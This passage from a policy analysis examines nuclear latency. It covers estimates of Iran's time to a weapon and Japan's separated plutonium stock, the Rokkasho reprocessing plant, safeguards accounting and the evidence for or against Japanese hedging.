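Inspectors can count centrifuges, weigh uranium and analyse stray particles at an enrichment plant, but they have much less to measure when a country works on the weapon itself. The metal for one bomb is small enough to handle in a workshop, and the other parts contain no uranium or plutonium for the IAEA to account for. Engineers can develop those parts years before the country has any weapons-grade uranium. The Arms Control Association considers work on the weapon easier to hide than enrichment, and its progress harder to quantify.

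Much of the work also has innocent explanations. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), which gives the main findings of a joint US intelligence estimate, describes Iranian research that has commercial and conventional military uses, some of which would also be of limited use for nuclear weapons. A full test explosion would be hard to disguise, because foreign governments and the sensor network built for the nuclear test-ban treaty would very likely detect it, but a government can skip the test if it accepts the risk that its bomb will fail.

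A 2011 IAEA report described Iranian attempts to turn HEU compounds into metal, work on a detonator, and studies of how to fit a warhead to the Shahab missile. The Congressional Research Service writes that other IAEA reports indicate Iran still has no viable weapon design or suitable detonation system, and that Iran may also lack experience in making uranium metal. James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, testified in 2016 that Iran faced no "insurmountable technical barriers", which implies that these gaps would delay Iran but not prevent it from building a weapon.

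### What the 2007 estimate counted

In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In a footnote, they defined the programme as weapon design, weaponisation and secret uranium conversion and enrichment. This definition excluded the declared enrichment plant at Natanz, where Iran was installing centrifuges quickly.

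The halt in weapon design did not change the US intelligence agencies' view of how soon Iran could have a bomb. They thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough HEU for one sometime between 2010 and 2015, and that late 2009 was possible but very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau expected 2013 or later. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, a study for the CIA, explains that the timing depended on the supply of fissile material, because designing the weapon was a well-understood engineering task. He criticises the agencies for never stating this in their main findings. A pause in weapon design caused little delay while Iran was still years away from having the material.

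The agencies nearly published the opposite conclusion. Their June 2007 draft repeated a 2005 judgement that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. After new information arrived, analysts spent months checking the old and new evidence, including whether Iran had planted it. The final estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. The agencies were this careful because of their 2002 estimate on Iraq, after which a presidential commission found that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about weapons of mass destruction.

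Even so, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, had only moderate confidence that the whole programme had stopped. All the agencies had only moderate confidence that it was still halted in mid-2007.

President Bush had the main findings declassified within days. The opening sentence about the halt dominated the coverage, and few readers noticed the footnote or the accompanying judgement that Iran was keeping its options open. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and Bush found that support for new sanctions had weakened.

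More seriously, some critics argued that if the agencies had needed four years to discover that the weapon work had stopped, they might need as long to discover that it had restarted. Treverton confirms that the National Intelligence Council was not sure it would notice a restart quickly. In 2025, US officials were still repeating the finding that the work had stopped.

### Estimates of the time to a weapon

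Published estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon measure different things. The Congressional Research Service reports the American estimates up to 2023. The Arms Control Association reports the Israeli estimate, which came from leaks of a threat assessment for the defence minister.

| Date | Estimator | What the estimate counted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US intelligence agencies | everything except producing the material | 1 year |
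| June 2020 | Israeli threat assessment | material for one bomb | 6 months |
| June 2020 | Israeli threat assessment | a finished bomb | about 2 years |
| April 2022 | State Department official | everything except producing the material, by the fastest reasonable path | about 1 year |
| March 2023 | Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | "an actual nuclear weapon" | several months |
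| Before the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence agencies | material and a bomb | 3 to 6 months |
| After the strikes, and still in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | material and a bomb | 9 months to 1 year |

The last two rows come from a Reuters story of 4 May 2026 by Slattery, Landay and Banco, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program*. Three anonymous sources told them that the estimate had not changed since the previous summer, despite two months of war. Readers of such stories get a range of months without the assumptions behind it, and Milley did not explain his assumptions either.

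President Trump gave a far shorter estimate, suggesting in March 2026 that Iran had been two to four weeks from a nuclear weapon. Scientific American's *Iran was nowhere close to a nuclear bomb, experts say* (2026) suggests that he may have been thinking of enrichment, since a fully working Iranian programme could have raised its 60 percent uranium to weapons grade within weeks.

### How the total can hold steady while breakout time collapses

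In 2015 the US agencies estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce the material and about a year for the weapon work. They still put the total at about one year, because they assumed that Iran would do both at once. The slower task then sets the total time:

T = max(M + c, W)

T is the time from the decision to a finished weapon, M is the breakout time and W is the time for all the weapon work. The last part of that work, c, cannot start until the uranium is available, because the core is made from it.

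Suppose c is one month. In 2015, breakout time (M) and weapon work (W) were both 12 months, so the total was 13 months. By 2022 the official estimate of breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, while a State Department official still put the weapon work at about a year. The total was then 12 months, so a 98 percent fall in breakout time had shortened the time to a weapon by only 8 percent.

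The total time Iran would have needed to build a weapon was nearly the same in 2015 and 2022, but the order of the work had changed. In 2015 Iran would have had to start enriching immediately, at plants that inspectors visited. In 2022 it could have spent almost eleven months on weapon work, most of it easy to hide, before starting to produce weapons-grade uranium. Other governments might therefore have had a year of warning in 2015 but only a few weeks in 2022.

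By June 2025 the official total had fallen to three to six months. Since producing the material would have taken less than a week, nearly all of that time must have been for weapon work. The agencies had apparently cut their estimate for this work by half or more in three years. Iran may have made progress on it. In early 2024 the agencies said publicly that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device, but they left this statement out of later assessments that year and in 2025.

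They may also have started counting a simpler weapon. According to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, Iran was reportedly interested near the end of the Biden administration in a bomb that would be hard to launch on a missile. Such a bomb would presumably take less time to build than a missile warhead. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

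After the June 2025 strikes the estimate rose to between nine months and a year. The bombing had wrecked the known enrichment plants, and Israel had killed leading nuclear scientists, so both M and W may have grown. The 2026 war hit mostly conventional military targets, and the estimate stayed the same. This did not surprise Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's programme. He points out in the full Reuters report, published by Ynet as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, that Iran still has all its nuclear material, as far as anyone knows, and probably keeps it deeper than American bombs can reach.

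The estimates of "about a year" in 2015 and 2026 therefore describe different situations. In 2015 Iran was about to have working plants but very little enriched uranium, whereas in 2026 it had more than 400 kg of uranium close to weapons grade but perhaps no working plant. Iran could shorten the 2026 delay by recovering its uranium and hiding a few cascades, without building anything on the scale of Natanz.

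American agencies gave conflicting assessments of the damage. They were judging buried sites that nobody could visit, and the president had already declared the mission a success. The Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment found the centrifuges largely intact, Fortune (2025) reported, and the White House called it "flat-out wrong".

The agencies also do not know how well Iran's remaining engineers could build a weapon. David Albright told Reuters that the killings made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended, since practical skill can be lost even when written knowledge survives.

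By July 2026 some US officials believed that Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, wanted a warhead for a long-range missile and saw less value in a crude bomb. If he insisted on such a warhead, Iran would probably need longer than the Reuters estimate for "a bomb". But the officials cautioned that much of their information about his views predated the war, in which an Israeli strike wounded him. He had not appeared in public since.

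### What earlier programmes did

Countries that have built a bomb provide the only direct measurements of how long the work takes. The table's dates for the decision and the first device come from Jacques Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). The plant dates are the commonly accepted ones and are approximate because most of the plants were secret.

| Country | Decision | First enrichment or reprocessing | First device | Role of civilian plants |
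|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1955 | HEU in January 1964 | October 1964 | none: it built its enrichment plant for weapons |
| India | 1964 | plutonium from 1964 | 1974 | large: a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, and a reprocessing plant of the civilian programme |
| Pakistan | 1972 | enrichment from 1978, weapons-grade in the early 1980s | about 1990, untested until 1998 | indirect: a secret plant based on centrifuge designs taken from Europe's civilian industry |
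| South Africa | 1974 | HEU in 1978 | 1979 | partial: a pilot enrichment plant that the government presented as civilian |
| North Korea | 1980 | plutonium from about 1990 | 2009, after a failed test in 2006 | a cover: a reactor and a "laboratory" described as peaceful |

The time from first bomb material to first device ranged from nine months in China to almost two decades in North Korea. China and South Africa had worked on the weapon while they were still building or starting up their enrichment plants, so each had a device soon after it had the uranium. Their records support the assumption that a government can develop a weapon while it prepares to produce the material.

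The long gaps are harder to interpret, because the dates alone don't show how much of a gap was technical difficulty and how much was diplomacy or indecision. India had plutonium from the start, but its leaders hesitated to use it, and it did not test until 1974. North Korea froze its plutonium plants from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, treat North Korea's plutonium programme as an example of a country building up its capability inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it.

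### Hymans on why programmes ran late

Hymans counted 17 countries that made a firm political decision to build nuclear weapons. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Most analysts would have expected programmes to get faster, because the necessary science had since become public and a black market in the technology had appeared.

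Hymans attributes the slowdown mainly to bad management. Scientists and engineers work well when their leaders respect their professional judgement, but he argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that rulers in countries with weak institutions tend to interfere. Money does not make up for this interference. The countries that failed had higher average incomes when they started than those that succeeded, and Iraq spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s without producing any highly enriched uranium. China's programme succeeded three years ahead of schedule because its head, General Nie Rongzhen, deferred to his experts and protected them from Maoist politics.

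After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also attempted something close to a breakout. It tried to make one bomb within months from HEU it already had, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied as reactor fuel. Hymans reports that the project ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. However, its engineers had less than half a year before American bombing began.

Reviewers of the book accepted that management matters but doubted that it explains as much as Hymans claims. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), Gaurav Kampani points out that Saddam Hussein mostly left his nuclear scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they achieved little. The same government succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Kampani suspects that weak industry and a shortage of skilled people mattered more. Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union had the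 kind of institutions that Hymans associates with failure, yet it ran the second most efficient programme in history. Hymans attributes this to Soviet leaders' respect for the scientists' autonomy. Fuhrmann thinks this supports the claim that good management speeds up a programme, but not the claim that a country's institutions determine how its leaders treat scientists. He also thinks that Hymans dismisses the leaders' will too quickly, since the speed of the American programme is hard to explain without the Second World War.

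The averages also rest on very few cases. The 17 years for late starters is the mean of 5, 18 and 29 years. Hymans himself calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", because governments conceal their programmes and scholars disagree about when each one began. Other lists do show the same trend.

### Why past delays may not apply to a country with plants

Hymans counts from the political decision, so for most countries his figure includes the years spent learning to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. A country that already has the plants has already learned this. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American nuclear weapons programme whom Hymans quotes as opponents of his view, believe that any well-industrialised country could build a bomb in under three years, and sooner if its energy industry already includes enrichment plants or plutonium-producing reactors.

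Hymans replies that nuclear experience has not made programmes faster, since most countries that started after 1970 already had a research reactor. But running a research reactor is very different from owning a large enrichment plant. By his own account, only India had easy access to separated fissile material when it decided to build a device. India took ten years, but its government in the 1960s was hesitant, so its case is not evidence of how fast a determined government with modern plants would be.

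South Africa may be a better guide. Its pilot enrichment plant was starting up when it made its decision in 1974, and it had a device in five years, by far the fastest of the late starters. Michael Chase, another reviewer, takes Hymans's own theory to mean that well-run countries such as Japan and South Korea could succeed relatively quickly, so the delays of badly run programmes are a poor guide to how long these countries would take.

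Enrichment has also become easier. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that basic centrifuges, a 1960s technology, may now be within the reach of developing countries. He examined 21 centrifuge programmes and found that 14 countries had succeeded with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, the same period in which Hymans finds that weapons programmes were slowing down. The two findings are compatible because Kemp counts working centrifuges and Hymans counts finished bombs, and a country could master centrifuges but still be badly organised for building a bomb.

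Iran is the hardest case to fit into this record. Hymans dates its project to 1985 and treats its slow progress as part of the general slowdown. But the US agencies believe that Iran stopped working on a weapon in 2003. If they are right, Iran was not trying to finish a bomb for most of the years since 1985, and those years provide no evidence of how long it would take if it tried.

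## Japan's separated plutonium in measurements and documents

Japan's breakout time has been zero for decades because the country already owns tonnes of separated plutonium, whereas Iran needed years of enrichment to bring its breakout time below a week. Inspectors check Japan's plutonium and the government publishes its weight to the kilogram, so nobody seriously disputes how much there is. Experts disagree about whether it would make a usable weapon, and about why Japan keeps so much of it.

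### What the 44.4 tonnes consist of

Japan had about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's report *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Only 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. Another 21.7 tonnes was in Britain and 12.8 tonnes in France, where reprocessing companies had separated it from Japanese fuel under contract. The table shows the form of the plutonium in Japan and converts it to significant quantities of 8 kg each.

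| Form and place | Plutonium | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly powder, at reprocessing plants | 3,781 kg | 473 |
| Powder and unfinished fuel, at a fuel fabrication plant | 3,267 kg | 408 |
| Finished fuel, at the same fabrication plant | 640 kg | 80 |
| Fresh fuel at commercial reactors | 1,700 kg | 213 |
| Fresh fuel at experimental fast reactors | 411 kg | 51 |
| Research facilities | 113 kg | 14 |
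| Total in Japan | 9,911 kg | 1,239 |

About 70 percent of the separated plutonium held in Japan is in powder or unfinished fuel, and nearly all the rest is in finished fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count and identify individual assemblies, but they have to weigh and sample powder.

By the same conversion, the whole stock comes to about 5,550 significant quantities, but that is not the number of bombs Japan could build. More than three-quarters of the plutonium is abroad, and Japan could not use it unless Britain or France shipped it. Most of the plutonium in Japan is mixed with uranium, so a weapon builder would first have to separate the two and turn the plutonium into metal. The significant quantity is also only an accounting threshold, so having more than 100 times as many as Iran had in June 2025 did not make Japan more than 100 times as dangerous.

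Japan's domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes in 2025, or about 160 significant quantities, although the country reprocessed nothing that year. The increase came from a shipment of French MOX fuel for the Takahama power station. Once the operator loads this fuel into a reactor, it will drop out of the statistics and become highly radioactive again. An analyst who looked only at the total would have mistaken a delivery that helps use up the plutonium for progress towards a bomb.

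No other country without nuclear weapons reports a similar amount of separated plutonium. According to the Cabinet Office, at the end of 2024 Germany held almost none, Belgium less than 50 kg and Switzerland less than 2 kg. Japan has a further 201 tonnes of plutonium in unreprocessed used fuel.

### How a fuel policy produced a stockpile

In the 1960s and 1970s Japan, like other countries, feared a uranium shortage and planned to build fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium from uranium-238 than they consume. Breeders need separated plutonium for their first fuel, so Japanese utilities paid British and French companies to reprocess their used fuel, mostly in the 1990s.

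Uranium stayed cheap, and the breeder reactors failed. Monju, Japan's prototype, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and hardly ran afterwards. In December 2016 the government decided to dismantle it. Joyo, a smaller experimental fast reactor, has been idle since 2007. In April 2026 its operator postponed the restart for a second time, and a new date will not come before the end of the year, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026).

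Japan had plutonium but no breeder reactors to burn it in, so the utilities planned to use it in ordinary reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. In 1997 they expected 16 to 18 reactors to be using MOX by 2010, consuming 8 to 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Local governments resisted, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 most reactors shut down for years.

Four reactors can now use MOX fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*, a briefing on changes to the reprocessing plan, gives 2.1 tonnes of plutonium a year as a guide to their combined use. They have used far less. *State of Separated Plutonium*, by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, compiles the official figures. Reactors took in 198 kg in 2021, 629 kg in 2022 and 631 kg in 2023, and none in 2020, 2024 or 2025. At the six-year average of about 240 kg a year,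 Japan would need some 180 years to use up its stock.

Part of the trouble is making the fuel. Britain closed its MOX plant in 2011 after losing its Japanese customers, so the 21.7 tonnes there has no obvious route into a reactor. New fuel comes from France. Japan's own MOX plant will start making fuel only in fiscal 2030, by the operator's current plan. (Japanese fiscal years run from April to March.)

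### Rokkasho's schedule

Japan is nevertheless preparing to separate more plutonium. Its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, is the only industrial-scale one in a country without nuclear weapons. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, a company owned mainly by the utilities, began building it in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports that the company has since postponed completion 27 times.

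Test runs began in 2006 but stopped for about three and a half years because of problems with a furnace that seals liquid waste in glass. After Fukushima, the plant had to meet stricter safety rules. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), also blames the company's management, because most senior executives come from the utilities and other shareholders and are not necessarily reprocessing experts.

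The official completion date is the end of March 2027, but it looks doubtful. The company finished explaining its design to the regulator in June 2026, more than six months late, and needed another three to four months to prepare an amended application. Saitama Shimbun's *再処理審査で原燃説明終了* (2026) reported that the review had no end date. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, had been saying for months that the plant would be late. In July an official of the national energy agency told him that it might be, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026).

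Plutonium production would not begin immediately after the plant is completed. The first three columns of the table follow the company's January 2026 plan, described in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* and in the Atomic Energy Commission's briefing. The planned use and the forecast of the total stock come from the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which reviews the companies' plans each year. Its forecasts end at fiscal 2028.

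| Fiscal year | Fuel reprocessed | Plutonium recovered | Plutonium used | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | none | none | 0.7 tonnes | 43.7 tonnes |
| 2027 | 70 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes | 43.6 tonnes |
| 2028 | 170 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | none | 45.0 tonnes |
| 2030 | 400 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | no forecast | no forecast |

The plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year, twice the 2030 figure. At that rate, it would separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to Takubo and von Hippel (2023) in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*. Even if the four MOX reactors used their full 2.1 tonnes a year, Japan's stock would grow by 4.5 tonnes annually.

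Such growth would break the policy Japan's Atomic Energy Commission set in 2018, when it promised to reduce the stock. *基調報告* (2026), a report by the anti-nuclear campaign group Gensuikin, gives the ceiling as 47.3 tonnes. Japan Nuclear Fuel plans to separate 0.7 tonnes in fiscal 2029 and 3.2 tonnes in 2030, which would raise the stock from the 45.0 tonnes forecast for 2028 to 48.9 tonnes if reactors used none. To keep it under the ceiling, reactors would have to use at least 1.6 tonnes in those two years, slightly more than they used in the six years to 2025. They could not use Rokkasho's plutonium, because turning it into fuel and delivering it takes about four years.

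The government could avoid the problem by running the plant slowly. The commission has asked the companies to keep supply and demand in balance, so Japan may never reach the 2030 figure even if the plant works. More delays would have the same effect.

### Breakout when the material already exists

Japan already has separated plutonium, so its breakout time is more usefully measured from the moment it would remove plutonium from safeguards, by expelling inspectors, taking it from a monitored store or secretly diverting it.

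The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within one month, but it estimates that converting fresh MOX into weapon components would take only one to three weeks. A country that had finished all other preparations could therefore, in principle, have the components ready before the month was up. In practice, the IAEA would probably detect an open seizure much sooner, because the stores have seals and cameras and an attempt to block inspectors would itself be a warning.

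With a breakout time of zero, the total time to a weapon is either the few weeks of final work on the material or the time for all the weapon work, whichever is longer. The weapon work would almost certainly take longer for Japan, because there is no public evidence that Japan has done any.

Few published estimates exist of how long Japan would take to build a nuclear weapon. In December 2006 the newspaper Sankei reported on an internal government paper that gave at least three to five years for a prototype warhead, at a cost of 200 to 300 billion yen. According to Sankei, the paper concluded that Japan could not turn its existing nuclear plants directly to weapons, and favoured a new reactor to make better plutonium. The estimate therefore includes years of producing material, which Japan could skip if it was willing to use the plutonium it has. It also comes from a single newspaper report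 about a paper that few outsiders have seen.

Opening the Rokkasho plant would not shorten Japan's breakout time, which is already zero because the country has more than 1,200 significant quantities of separated plutonium at home. At full capacity, the plant would separate another significant quantity about every eleven hours, increasing the number of bombs Japan could eventually make. It would also keep large amounts of plutonium moving through pipes and tanks, where inspectors find it harder to measure than in a sealed store.

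### Whether reactor-grade plutonium makes a usable weapon

Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is at least 93 percent plutonium-239. According to the Cabinet Office's figures, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 together make up only 67 percent of Japan's domestic stock, a share typical of plutonium from power reactor fuel. Most of the rest is plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons that make a weapon harder to design and its explosive yield less certain. The mixture also gives off more heat and radiation than weapon-grade plutonium, which makes it harder to handle.

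In 1962 the United States tested a weapon made from what it called reactor-grade plutonium. It disclosed the test in 1977 and later said that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the plutonium had come from Britain. The test proves less than people often claim, because the definition of reactor-grade has since narrowed and the government has never published the plutonium's composition. In 1962 American officials used the term for plutonium with more than 7 percent plutonium-240, whereas the threshold today is about 19 percent. Gregory Jones, one of Wohlstetter's co-authors in 1979, later estimated the plutonium-240 content at 20 to 23 percent. That would meet the modern definition, but the plutonium would still be better suited to weapons than most of Japan's.

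The official American view rests on classified design knowledge rather than on that one test, so outsiders cannot check the calculations behind it. In a 1997 assessment of how to dispose of surplus plutonium, the Department of Energy concluded that almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes could be used in a weapon. It judged that a country with a simple first-generation design could count on a yield of one or a few kilotons and would probably get more, and that an advanced weapon state could use reactor-grade plutonium to make weapons roughly as good as its existing ones. Hans Blix, then the head of the IAEA, wrote in 1990 that his safeguards department did not dispute that reactor-grade plutonium could be used in a weapon.

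Most dissenters have come from the nuclear industry or from countries that reprocess. Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese diplomat and nuclear engineer, wrote in 1993 that reactor-grade plutonium was "quite unfit to make a bomb". Bruno Pellaud, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department after Blix wrote his letter, argued in 2002 that plutonium from fuel that had spent a long time in the reactor was practically unusable, and that the IAEA should treat it as less sensitive. Both could point out that no country is known to have built its arsenal from such material.

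A simpler explanation for that fact is that every government that wanted plutonium weapons could build a reactor that made plutonium better suited to them, and most did so before they had a large power industry. Their choice shows what weapon builders prefer when they have alternatives. A government that suddenly wanted a bomb and had only power-reactor plutonium would instead have to weigh a less predictable weapon against years of delay.

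The people with access to weapon designs have said publicly and repeatedly that plutonium like Japan's can be used in weapons, even though their government had commercial reasons not to say so. Their view deserves more weight than the dissenters'. The objections still matter for timing, because a first-time builder would have more difficulty with Japan's plutonium than with weapons-grade material and could be less sure of the result without a test. Japan's stock can therefore be treated as usable in weapons, but not as a stock of nearly finished weapons.

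### What the accounts could miss

Inspectors cannot count dissolved fuel, so they measure the plutonium entering a reprocessing plant and compare it with the measured amounts that leave and remain inside. The IAEA expects this comparison to have an uncertainty of about 1 percent of the plutonium throughput. At Rokkasho's design capacity, that would be 66 kg of plutonium a year, or about eight significant quantities.

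This figure is one standard deviation, so an honest operator could easily have a gap of that size in its yearly accounts. Someone who diverted a significant quantity over the year could therefore hide it within ordinary measurement error. Better instruments reduce this error, but it still grows with the size of the plant, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

The IAEA supplements the yearly accounts at Rokkasho with its own monitoring equipment and an on-site laboratory, and it plans to keep inspectors there around the clock while the plant operates. Inspectors also balance the accounts more than once a year and watch the routes by which plutonium could leave. A thief would have to defeat these measures as well, though none of them makes the accounts more precise.

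The Cabinet Office reports that 3.2 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Japan's reprocessing plants in 2025. It attributes such differences to measurement errors and to plutonium sticking to equipment. The figure is small because the plants separated no plutonium that year, so it doesn't indicate how much would be unaccounted for at Rokkasho at full output.

### Evidence of a wish to keep the option open

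None of these measurements shows what Japan intends to do with the plutonium. The strongest written evidence of hedging is a paper that a policy planning committee in the Foreign Ministry wrote in September 1969, before almost all of the plutonium was separated. The committee wrote that Japan should not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being, but should always keep the economic and technical ability to make them and should not let others restrict that ability. The Mainichi newspaper reported on the paper in 1994, and the ministry released it in 2010.

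The paper's position is close to a definition of hedging, but the paper was an internal discussion among officials, and the ministry said it had never been government policy. The officials wrote it while debating what Japan would give up by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, accepting the kind of restriction that the committee had wanted to avoid.

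In a second study from those years, academics advised Japan against building nuclear weapons. The Cabinet's research office, an intelligence body, had commissioned them to examine whether the country could and should do so. They produced reports in 1968 and 1970, which the Asahi newspaper revealed in 1994. The academics thought Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs without great technical difficulty, but that an arsenal would cost a great deal, isolate Japan diplomatically and fail to make a small, crowded country safer. Writers often cite this study as proof of secret ambitions, even though the government was advised not to build the weapons.

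Some politicians have described Japan's civilian nuclear technology as a deterrent. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, then leader of an opposition party, said he had told a Chinese official that Japan had enough plutonium for 3,000 to 4,000 warheads, though he had a reason to exaggerate when addressing China. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister and later prime minister, said that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its power reactors because they would let it make a warhead in a short time, which he called a "tacit nuclear deterrent". These remarks show that at least some senior politicians value Japan's latency, but not that anyone designed the fuel policy to create it.

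In December 2025, Japanese media quoted an unnamed official in Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's office as saying that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The official called this a personal opinion, and the government responded by reaffirming its existing policy. In *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu 2026), Lu Xiaoyue, a columnist for China's state news agency, presents such remarks as part of a plan for Japan to acquire nuclear weapons step by step.

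Most of the 2026 debate concerns Japan's Three Non-Nuclear Principles rather than separated plutonium. Under the principles, which date from 1967, Japan does not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let others bring them in. On 14 October 2026 Takaichi told parliament that the government was upholding the principles but that there was "still room for discussion" about their wording in its security documents, which are due for revision by the end of the year. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), relaying a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, notes that before taking office she had long wanted to revise the third principle. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi has said since July that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo".

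In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams Japan's growing nuclear ambitions* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called Takaichi's remarks evidence of growing nuclear ambitions. But changing the third non-nuclear principle would allow American ships or aircraft to bring American nuclear weapons to Japan, which would not require any Japanese plutonium. It might even reduce the demand for a Japanese bomb by making the American guarantee more credible. These statements are weak evidence about the stockpile, but they show that it has become acceptable to raise a subject Japanese ministers long avoided, which may matter more in the future than it does now.

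### Evidence of an ordinary fuel policy

Japan's Atomic Energy Basic Act of 1955 limits nuclear research and use to peaceful purposes. In 2012 the Diet, Japan's parliament, added a clause stating that nuclear safety measures should contribute to national security, among other aims. Critics at home and in South Korea suspected that the clause could open the way to weapons, while the government said it referred to safeguards and protection against terrorism. The 1955 limit stayed in place and is an obstacle to any official who wanted to start weapon work quietly, but a government with enough votes could repeal it.

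Inspection provides better evidence. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 2025. It had found no sign of diversion of declared material or of undeclared material or activities. The agency can draw this "broader conclusion" only for countries that accept its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information. It never reached that conclusion for Iran, and this explains why other governments treat the two countries so differently better than the size of their stockpiles does. The conclusion covers only Japan's activities in 2025, so it cannot rule out hedging.

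Japan would also lose a great deal by breaking out. It imports almost all its uranium, and its agreements with suppliers limit what it may do with the fuel. Its 1988 agreement with the United States gives it advance permission to reprocess fuel of American origin, but only for peaceful purposes. If Japan broke its safeguards agreement, the United States could end cooperation and demand the material back. Since the 1988 agreement's initial 30-year term ended in 2018, either government has also been able to end it with six months' notice. A Japanese government that wanted a bomb badly enough might still accept these losses.

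None of this explains why Japan continues to reprocess. Including reprocessing, MOX fuel costs roughly ten times as much as ordinary uranium fuel, and a purely commercial operator would have stopped long ago. Outsiders who suspect Japan of nuclear hedging treat this expense as their best evidence.

The politics of nuclear waste offers another explanation. Reactor operators keep used fuel in cooling pools, and Associated Press' *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026) describes Japan as running out of space for it. Japan also has no permanent disposal site for the waste reprocessing would leave, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) points out. As long as Rokkasho is officially about to open, utilities can tell the towns around their reactors that the fuel will leave one day.

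Aomori prefecture has made it hard for Japan to abandon reprocessing. The Rokkasho site stores nearly 3,000 tonnes of used fuel. In a 1998 agreement with the prefecture and Rokkasho village, Japan Nuclear Fuel promised to take measures such as shipping the fuel out if reprocessing became extremely difficult. The fuel would then have to go back to reactor sites that have little room for it, and some reactors might have to shut. The prefecture and the village also receive large payments for hosting the site.

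Governor Miyashita refused to let a storage site at Mutsu, also in Aomori, accept about 60 tonnes of used fuel in fiscal 2026 because Rokkasho still had no clear completion date, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Aomori Blocks 2026 Spent-Fuel Shipment to Mutsu Interim Storage*. He wanted proof that the fuel would not stay for good. This creates pressure to finish Rokkasho that does not depend on any interest in nuclear weapons.

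The utilities have little reason to oppose reprocessing, because they can pass the cost on to their customers and a 2016 law protects the funding even if a utility goes bankrupt. Cancelling the plant would force them to admit that the used fuel they have kept as a future resource is waste.

### Weighing the evidence on Japan

Japan has also acted in ways that a government intent on keeping a weapon option would probably have avoided. It left most of its plutonium in Europe for decades. In 2016 it sent the United States 331 kg of plutonium, about 40 significant quantities, from a research facility. Much of this was weapons-grade and therefore far better suited to bombs than the rest of Japan's stock.

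The size of Japan's plutonium stock is poor evidence of nuclear hedging. A few hundred kilograms would be enough for a first arsenal, and holding 44 tonnes raises suspicion and storage costs without shortening the time to a first weapon. Failed breeder reactors, slow use of MOX fuel and foreign reprocessing contracts explain the total much better than a military plan does.

The waste and hedging explanations are compatible, however. Officials may continue reprocessing because of Aomori and the cooling pools, and a few may also be glad of the weapons option it gives Japan. The 1969 paper and Ishiba's remarks are evidence that some people in government have thought this way. On the public evidence, Japan's latency is mainly a by-product, though some of its politicians value it.

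Future decisions could show more clearly whether waste politics alone explains Japan's plutonium separation. Some towns have begun to accept dry casks, air-cooled containers that can hold used fuel safely at reactor sites for decades. If enough of them do, the utilities will no longer need Rokkasho to keep their reactors running. If the government then insisted on separating more plutonium than Japan's reactors could burn, that policy would be much harder to explain by waste politics alone.

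### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

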